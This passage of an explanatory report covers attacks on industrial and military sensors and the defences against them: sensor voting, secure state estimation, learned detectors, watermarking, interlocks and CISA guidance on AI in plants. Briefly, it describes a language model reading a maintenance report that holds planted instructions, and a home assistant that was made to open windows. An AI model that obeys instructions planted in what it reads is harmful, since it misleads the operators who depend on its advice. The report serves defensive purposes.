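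China denies responsibility, and its foreign ministry dismissed the 2023 findings as disinformation. But in April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials at a private meeting had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The American participants took the remarks as an admission, though the newspaper's sources called them ambiguous.

### False intruders and false drones

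Guards cannot watch every metre of a long fence, so they rely on cameras, radar and sensors that detect vibration. An attacker could hide an intruder by replaying video of an empty fence, or set off false alarms by shaking the fence. If a fence sensor produced 30 false alarms in a night and each took ten minutes to check, one patrol would spend five hours on them. The guards might start to ignore that stretch of fence or switch off its sensor, and a real intruder could then cross it undetected.

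Small drones are hard to detect by radar because they can look like birds, so counter-drone systems also use cameras and detect the radio signals between a drone and its operator. A false radar echo could cause a base to stop flights or jam radio signals, and the jamming might disrupt the base's own drones.

In December 2023, unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 nights, and officials have not publicly said who was flying them. A year later, the FBI received more than 5,000 reports of drones in and around New Jersey, some of them near military sites, but only about 100 produced leads worth investigating. US agencies said that people had mistaken aeroplanes, helicopters and stars for drones. The reports show how hard it can be to confirm that a drone is present, but they are weak evidence of how often sensors fail, because most were errors by human observers.

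### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

A weapon that acts on false data can kill the wrong people, even when a human operates it. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile because of how it was flying, and the battery had received no valid signal identifying it as friendly. The operators had about a minute to decide and trusted the system. No attacker was involved, but someone who could block an identification signal or falsify a radar track might cause a similar mistake.

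The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. The directive lists spoofing, jamming, decoys and cyberattacks among the possible causes of failure, along with ordinary malfunctions and human error.

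Designers must enable commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed services must test each weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon cannot stay within the time and area its operators intended, it must break off the attack or request instructions. Its controls must show its status clearly and let operators switch its functions off. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that a person has chosen, must not select new ones if it loses contact with its operator.

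A weapon can keep to its permitted area only if it has its correct position. False satellite signals, which may have sent Ukrainian drones into the Baltic states, could lead an armed drone outside its area while its software still placed it inside. The rule to stop or ask for instructions on leaving the area would not help, because the software would not detect that the drone had left. Realistic tests might expose this weakness before the weapon entered service.

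The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. One exception covers human-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks and do not select people as targets. A base facing a swarm of drones may need such a weapon, because nobody could approve each shot in time. But the supervisor would have only seconds to notice a false target and might have no information beyond what the weapon displayed.

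### Pentagon rules for operational technology

In July 2025 the Pentagon ordered all its components to apply a security approach called zero trust to their operational technology as well as their office computers. Under zero trust, a network keeps checking the identity and permissions of users and devices, even those already inside it. An attacker who took over a smart meter on a base would then find it much harder to reach the cooling system.

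Detailed guidance followed in November 2025. It lists 105 activities, 84 as the minimum and 21 for a more advanced level, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance*. The activities include keeping an inventory of everyone who uses a control system.

*Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), warns that ordinary IT security methods can be dangerous in a plant, where an automatic software update could restart a controller while a pump is running. The guidance asks staff to reduce such risks before they install anything, often by testing it in a simulation or on test equipment. It also covers systems with no permanent outside connection, because an insider, a technician's laptop or a USB stick can still carry an attack into them. Managers can drop activities that do not suit a system if they record the reason.

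These rules apply only to equipment that the Pentagon owns, so they do not cover civilian power and water companies outside the base. They cover the power lines that supply a weapon but not its targeting or firing systems, which will get separate guidance. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), produced with the Pentagon and others, offers advice to a wider range of organisations.

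There is some evidence of progress. In December 2026 David Koch, head of research at the Defense Logistics Agency, said a pilot project to apply zero trust to heating and cooling systems was going well, though this is an official's view of one pilot in his own agency (Federal News Network, *DLA bringing power of R&D to zero trust challenges*, 2026). The same week, *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) reported that defence leaders were still working to secure old hardware.

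The Pentagon has set a 2027 deadline for zero trust. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) describes a reported breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud computing platform, and cites experts who see zero trust as a continually changing goal that the Pentagon cannot finish. The breach involved office computing, so it is not direct evidence about pumps or chillers. There appears to be no public count of how many bases have completed the 84 minimum zero trust activities for such equipment.

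## Defences that limit what a false reading can do

The Pentagon's zero trust rules aim to stop intruders from reaching a controller or moving through its network. Engineers also have to plan for an intruder who gets through, and for false signals that reach a sensor without any intrusion. They can use sensors to check one another and software to look for signs of tampering. If a reading turns out to be false, the controller can stop using it. A separate device can also stop the machine, whatever the controller does.

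### Keeping intruders out

Taking controllers off the open internet would have prevented several of the documented attacks. The intruder who opened the Norwegian dam valve and those who rewrote programs in American plants all connected to equipment exposed to the internet. The FBI and its partner agencies advise owners to route remote access through a gateway, a separate computer that checks who is connecting and monitors the session. A gateway can require a second proof of identity even if the PLC behind it cannot. But some contractors maintain the equipment over an internet connection, so a small utility that closes that connection has to give them another way in.

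Separate networks limit what an intruder can reach. In Lviv, no barrier separated the router from the heating controllers. A barrier that accepted commands only from the utility's own control computers could have stopped the attack at the router. A similar barrier in the Jeep could have kept commands sent through the entertainment system from reaching the brakes.

Authentication lets a device reject orders from an unknown sender. It would probably have kept the Dallas sirens silent, provided that each command also included a value that changed every time, so that replaying a recording would fail. Authentication does not help when a genuine sender passes on a harmful order. The Norwegian valve received its command from an authorised panel, and the windows in the Gemini experiment opened on a genuine command from the home assistant.

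Some PLCs have a physical switch that blocks changes to the program until someone turns it by hand, which a remote intruder cannot do. Such a switch could have protected the programs in the American plants, but not the operator displays that run on other computers. The FBI and its partners warn engineers to check the program before they set the switch, because it also locks in any changes an attacker has already made.

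These measures might not have protected the centrifuges at Natanz, because Stuxnet did not need an internet connection to reach their controllers. A write-protection switch would have blocked Stuxnet only until an engineer next turned the protection off to load a program.

An attacker can use a laser, a loudspeaker or a false satellite signal to deceive a sensor without access to the network. Shielding and signal authentication stop some of these attacks, but a designer has to assume that a false reading will sometimes get through.

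### Comparing several sensors

Suppose three thermometers in a room read 20, 20 and 35 degrees, and the 35 is false. The false reading raises the average to 25, but the median, the middle value when the readings are in order, stays at 20 however large the false reading becomes.

| Readings (°C) | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20, 20, 35 | 25 | 20 |
| 20, 20, 350 | 130 | 20 |
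| 20, 35, 35 | 30 | 35 |

The median is reliable as long as fewer than half of the sensors are false, because it then lies within the range of the true readings. For example, if two of five thermometers are false, at most two readings can lie below the median, so it cannot be higher than all three true readings. Likewise, at most two readings can lie above it, so it cannot be lower than all three.

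Most machines have sensors of different kinds, and the quantities they measure change over time. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when a computer can still recover the truth. They describe the machine by

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k + e_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the machine's true condition at step $k$, and $A$ describes how that condition changes from one step to the next. The matrix $C$ gives the reading each sensor should produce, and $e_k$ is what the attacker adds to the readings, which is zero for every sensor the attacker does not control. Adding known commands to the first equation does not change the result.

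Suppose an attacker controls at most $s$ sensors and the defender does not know which. The defender can always recover the system's true condition if and only if any two different conditions would at some point produce different readings in more than $2s$ sensors. For example, two sensors are not enough to measure the depth of water in a tank if an attacker may control either one. If the water is 2 metres deep, the attacker can make the first sensor show 3. If it is 3 metres deep, the attacker can make the second sensor show 2. Both cases produce the same readings, so no software could determine the real depth from them.

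With $p$ sensors in total, $s$ must therefore be less than $p/2$. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all systems reach this limit, so they can tolerate one false sensor out of three or two out of five. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) gives an equivalent condition, which is that after any $2s$ sensors are removed, the rest must still determine the machine's state.

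A car with two position sensors and a speedometer cannot always correct a false position reading. If an attacker shifts one sensor's position reading by a constant 100 metres, both position sensors still show the car moving at the same speed. That speed matches the speedometer, so the car cannot use the speedometer to tell which position is right. Only two of the three sensors measure position, which is too few to correct an attack on even one of them.

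Finding the false sensors can also take a lot of computing. A direct search tries sets of suspect sensors until it finds the smallest set that explains the readings, and 20 sensors have about a million possible sets. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies. For three thermometers measuring one steady temperature, this method gives the median. But it may tolerate fewer false sensors than a full search.

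Wei Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, argues that the limit of one half is too strict. Liu's method calculates a candidate answer from each of many small groups of sensors and looks for one that recurs. If five thermometers read 20, 20, 28, 31 and 35, the method can pick out 20 because it repeats, even though the other three readings are false. But an attacker who controls three thermometers can make them all read 35, which then becomes the most common answer. Liu considers it very hard for an attacker to prevent recovery, which seems optimistic if the attacker can coordinate the false readings. The method also assumes that true readings contain no random error.

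According to *Secure Estimation in the Presence of Integrity Attacks*, if half or more of the sensors may be false, the best protection against the worst case is to ignore all of them and rely on prior knowledge, such as the usual temperature for the season. A defender can sometimes do better by choosing an action that is safe under every condition that fits the readings. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes cases in which only a limited number of conditions fit. If four thermometers in a server room read 20, 20, 35 and 35, either pair could be right, but turning on the cooling is safe in both cases.

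### Shared networks and suppliers

A single intrusion can falsify more than half of the sensors if they share a weakness. Fawzi and colleagues point out that an attacker can falsify a sensor's readings by attacking either the sensor or the link that carries them. If three thermometers send their readings through one network device, an intruder who takes over that device can change all three readings and so choose the median.

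Suppose each thermometer has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker controls at least two of the three is

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or 0.03%. If the shared network device also has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of losing the majority rises to at least 1%, more than 30 times as high. Buying a fourth and fifth thermometer would not help if they used the same device.

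A shared supplier creates the same problem. The accelerometer tests showed that sensors of the same model respond similarly to the same tone, so a single loudspeaker could disturb several of them. A flaw in the supplier's software would also be in every unit. The neighbouring American utilities with similar networks may have shared such a weakness.

Thermometers from different makers, on separate wiring, give better protection than identical ones. So do sensors that work on different principles, such as a pressure sensor at the bottom of a tank and a float at the top. Mixed sensors cost more to buy and maintain, and their ordinary errors differ, which makes small discrepancies harder to interpret.

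### How well learned detectors work

A plant with too few sensors for a majority vote can compare its readings with a physical model, although a patient attacker may stay below the alarm threshold. Building such a model for every pump and valve takes a lot of work. Machine-learning detectors avoid some of this work by learning normal operation from recorded data.

Researchers often test these detectors on small working plants that they attack on purpose. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports results for two, the SWaT water treatment plant and the WADI water distribution network. On the combined measure, where 1 is perfect, a new detector scored 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI. A rival detector caught 77% of the attack data on SWaT, slightly more than the new one. Three of WADI's 15 attacks changed the readings by less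 than their normal random variation, which limits what any detector trained without examples of attacks could catch.

Many earlier papers reported attack detectors with detection rates above 99%. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, suspected that these detectors had learned to recognise only particular attacks. Researchers usually train a detector on a random sample of normal and attack data, then test it on the rest, which contains the same types of attack. When the team left one type out of the training data and tested for it, detection rates for some types fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%. A plant using such a detector might therefore miss new types of attack.

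Detectors have trouble with new conditions as well as new attacks. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real liquid-sodium facility. Blakely altered recordings of normal operation from both in the same ways, for example by replaying old readings or making small, plausible changes to setpoints. In the main comparison, the altered values went beyond what normal operation had produced but stayed within each sensor's permitted range, so a simple limit alarm would have missed them.

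Blakely allowed each detector to raise false alarms on 0.1% of normal data. For a detector that checks the plant once a second, that would be

$$86{,}400 \times 0.001 \approx 86 \text{ false alarms a day}$$

while one that checks once a minute would give between one and two. On the simulator, the classical methods, which use established statistics such as how readings normally rise and fall together, caught 100% of the altered data for six of the seven types of disturbance. Neural networks reached 89% or better on only two types. On data from the real facility, detection rates fell unevenly across detectors and disturbances, and the neural networks did worst.

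The detectors ranked in a broadly similar order in both places, so a simulator can help an engineer choose between them. But it cannot show how often the chosen detector will catch an attack in a particular plant. The study also covered only two processes, so it is weak evidence that classical methods are better in general.

The disturbances in Blakely's study were not designed to evade particular detectors. An attacker who can adapt would probably evade detection more often, as suggested by the simulated vehicle attacks that did not trigger most monitors. Most tests also assume that nobody has tampered with a detector's training data, according to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026). If that data contains an attack, the detector may learn to treat the attack as normal.

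### Watermarking commands

Watermarking adds small random changes to a controller's commands. This can expose a replay attack, in which recorded sensor readings replace live ones, because the recorded readings don't show the effects of the latest changes.

Suppose a controller makes a pump run slightly faster or slower at each step, depending on a coin toss, and the water pressure responds at once. Let $w_k$ be the change at step $k$, either $+a$ or $-a$, and let $r_k$ be the gap between the measured pressure and the pressure the controller would expect without the change. After $N$ readings, the software calculates

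$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k r_k$$

If each change in speed changes the pressure by $g$ times that amount, $M$ is about $g a^2$ for live readings. Replayed readings are unrelated to the new coin tosses, so $M$ stays close to zero.

A small watermark takes time to detect. If the random error in each reading has a standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value of $M$ for live readings exceeds its own typical error by a factor of

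$$\frac{g\,a\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}$$

If the watermark changes the pressure by only a fifth of $\sigma$, the factor after 400 readings is 4, which is enough to distinguish live readings from a replay quite reliably. At one reading a second, that takes just under seven minutes. Halving the watermark would disturb the pump less, but detection would take four times as long, and an attacker could do a lot of damage in those 27 minutes or so.

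Watermarking does not detect every false reading. If an attacker adds 8 degrees to a live temperature reading, the watermark's effect remains in the altered reading. An attacker who can read the commands and has an accurate model of the plant can also calculate the watermark's expected effect and add it to the false readings. Das and colleagues note that one watermarking test with proven performance assumes a particular kind of random error and type of attack.

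In 2016, Ko, Satchidanandan and Kumar at Texas A&M University tried the method on small model vehicles in a laboratory. It detected false position readings in time to prevent collisions. Owners of real plants may be less willing to use it, because they would have to disturb equipment that is working properly.

### Probing and disabling false sensors

After an alarm sounds, the controller must still determine which sensors to trust, often within seconds, to keep the machine under control. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) tests a way to do this on a simulated inverted pendulum, in which a pole is balanced on a moving cart and the pole falls if the controller reacts wrongly.

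The cart had a wheel sensor that measured its position and speed, a camera that measured its position and the angle of the pole, and a motion sensor that measured acceleration and how fast the pole was turning. Because these measurements overlapped, a false reading from one sensor could corrupt several parts of the estimate, and an alarm did not immediately show which sensor was responsible.

The software therefore keeps a probability $\pi$ that each sensor is under attack and updates it with every new piece of evidence:

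$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \frac{\pi L}{\pi L + (1 - \pi)}$$

$L$ is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the sensor were under attack than if it were not. If $\pi$ is 0.5 and $L$ is 4, the new probability of an attack is 0.8. When this probability is high enough, the software disables the sensor and recalculates the cart's recent movements without its readings.

If the software cannot determine whether the suspect sensor has corrupted the estimate, it can push the cart in the way whose result should differ most between the two cases. It rules out pushes that would be unsafe in either case.

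Andersson and Dán compared two versions of this method with five alternatives, in 50 simulated runs for each type of attack. One alternative had no defence, three reduced the influence of suspicious readings, and one ignored every sensor during an attack and relied on predictions. Without an attack, the pole never fell under any method. When the wheel sensor gave false readings for only half a second, some of the alternatives kept the pole up every time. In the longer attacks, all five alternatives failed in every run. The one with no defence acted on the false readings, while the other four relied on predictions that drifted further from reality the longer the attack lasted.

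Both versions of the new method failed much less often. The version that could probe did better than the one that only interpreted alarms, especially when the attacker falsified several sensors. In one test, an attack on the wheel sensor ended while an attack on the motion sensor continued. The probing version detected sooner that the wheel sensor was reliable again.

These results come from one simulated machine and false readings of fixed size. The researchers assumed that the attacker could not change the commands or the detection software, and left tests on real vehicles for later. This kind of probing also works only if the machine's response depends on its condition. For example, the same push affects an upright pole differently from a leaning one. But in a straight-sided tank, adding ten litres of water raises the level by the same amount whether the water was 2 or 3 metres deep, so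 it would not reveal which depth was correct.

A waterworks usually has more time to recover. Staff can switch to manual operation, find the controller that an intruder has changed and reload its program from a backup. The FBI and its partners advise owners to keep those backups offline and test them.

### Interlocks that share nothing with the controller

If all these defences fail, a safety interlock can still stop the machine at a fixed limit. Suppose a boiler's controller is set to hold the water at 60 degrees, and its safety cut-out is set to switch off the burner at 95. If both use the same thermometer and an attacker makes it read 50, the controller keeps heating and the cut-out never trips. If the cut-out had its own thermometer and was wired directly to the burner's power supply, it would trip at 95 degrees whatever the controller did.

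Sharing a network is just as dangerous. In the American plants, intruders who could rewrite a PLC's program could also disable its shutdown and alarm functions. A simple mechanical device such as a spring-loaded valve avoids this weakness, because it opens when the pressure is high enough and has no program for intruders to rewrite.

Large chemical plants need more complicated protection, so they use computers called safety controllers, which monitor several quantities and shut the process down in a set order. In August 2017, an emergency shutdown stopped a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Investigators found malware on a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. The security company FireEye described the malware in December 2017 and named it Triton.

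The attackers had reached that computer through the plant's other networks and were trying to rewrite the safety controllers' programs. When some controllers failed an internal check, they shut the plant down, as designed. An earlier shutdown in June had looked like an equipment fault. The controllers had a physical key switch that could have blocked the changes, but somebody had left it in the programming position.

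Nobody was hurt, and the attackers' further plans are uncertain. With the safety controllers disabled, a later attack on the ordinary controls could have caused an explosion or released toxic gas. In 2022, American prosecutors made public charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. The case shows that attackers will target safety systems directly, so a safety controller needs as much protection from intruders as the equipment it guards.

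Even a sound interlock protects only against the danger its designers anticipated, and shutting a machine down protects people only if stopping is safe. A boiler can safely switch off, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a hospital still needs water after a pump shuts down.

### Rules for adding AI to a plant

In December 2025, CISA and its partners advised that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. A safety cut-out must respond to the same danger in the same way every time, but developers usually build some randomness into a language model's answers.

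The agencies also recommend pushing data out of the plant to AI systems without giving them permanent access to the plant's network. A language model in the company's office might read a maintenance report containing planted instructions and give bad advice, but if data can only flow outwards, the model cannot send a command to a pump. This arrangement does not make the advice reliable, because false sensor readings leave the plant along with the true ones.

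Plants should also be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance how poor an AI system's results must be before they do so. Owners should ask suppliers for products that work without a constant internet connection and have AI features that can be turned off. These requests could become important as more equipment comes with AI built in, because a utility cannot fall back to other controls if it cannot turn the AI off.

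A fallback also needs protection. If an AI system optimises a pump's timing and a PLC takes over when it fails, the PLC still needs true readings and an unaltered program. The intruders in the American plants changed that kind of conventional logic. Manual control depends on practised staff, and the agencies warn that relying on AI may erode their skills.

The guidance is not legally binding. It draws on the agencies' judgement and established engineering practice, and includes no tests of how much each measure reduces the risk. The agencies leave open whether current methods for explaining an AI model's decisions are good enough for industrial plants.

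### When the operator has the same false data

The agencies recommend limiting AI's direct control of equipment unless a person reviews or approves its actions. That person may know something the model doesn't, such as that a contractor is draining a tank that day. But they are a weak safeguard if they rely on the same false data as the model.

Suppose a display shows 3 metres both when the liquid in a tank is 3 metres deep and when the tank is overflowing. An operator who has only the display will make the same decision in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them. More training, closer attention to the screen or advice from an AI system that receives the same reading cannot change that.

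The operator needs evidence from sources the attacker has not altered. The guidance suggests training staff to check AI results against other sensors, such as vibration or voltage sensors, and against their own senses. A person beside the tank, for example, can hear it overflowing. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had evidence of this kind and still trusted the GPS, so staff also need clear instructions about what to do when their sources conflict.

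Operators also need enough time to act. CISA and its partners warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before they know about it. In the experimental water plant, a hidden attack could make the water dangerously acidic in little more than five minutes. An operator who takes ten minutes to reach the tank would arrive too late, so an independent acidity sensor would have to close the acid valve automatically.

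For slower processes, a routine walk around the plant may be enough. Staff should do it on a fixed schedule, because a convincing false display won't make them suspicious. A small waterworks could have someone compare the mechanical gauges with the screen at the start of every shift.
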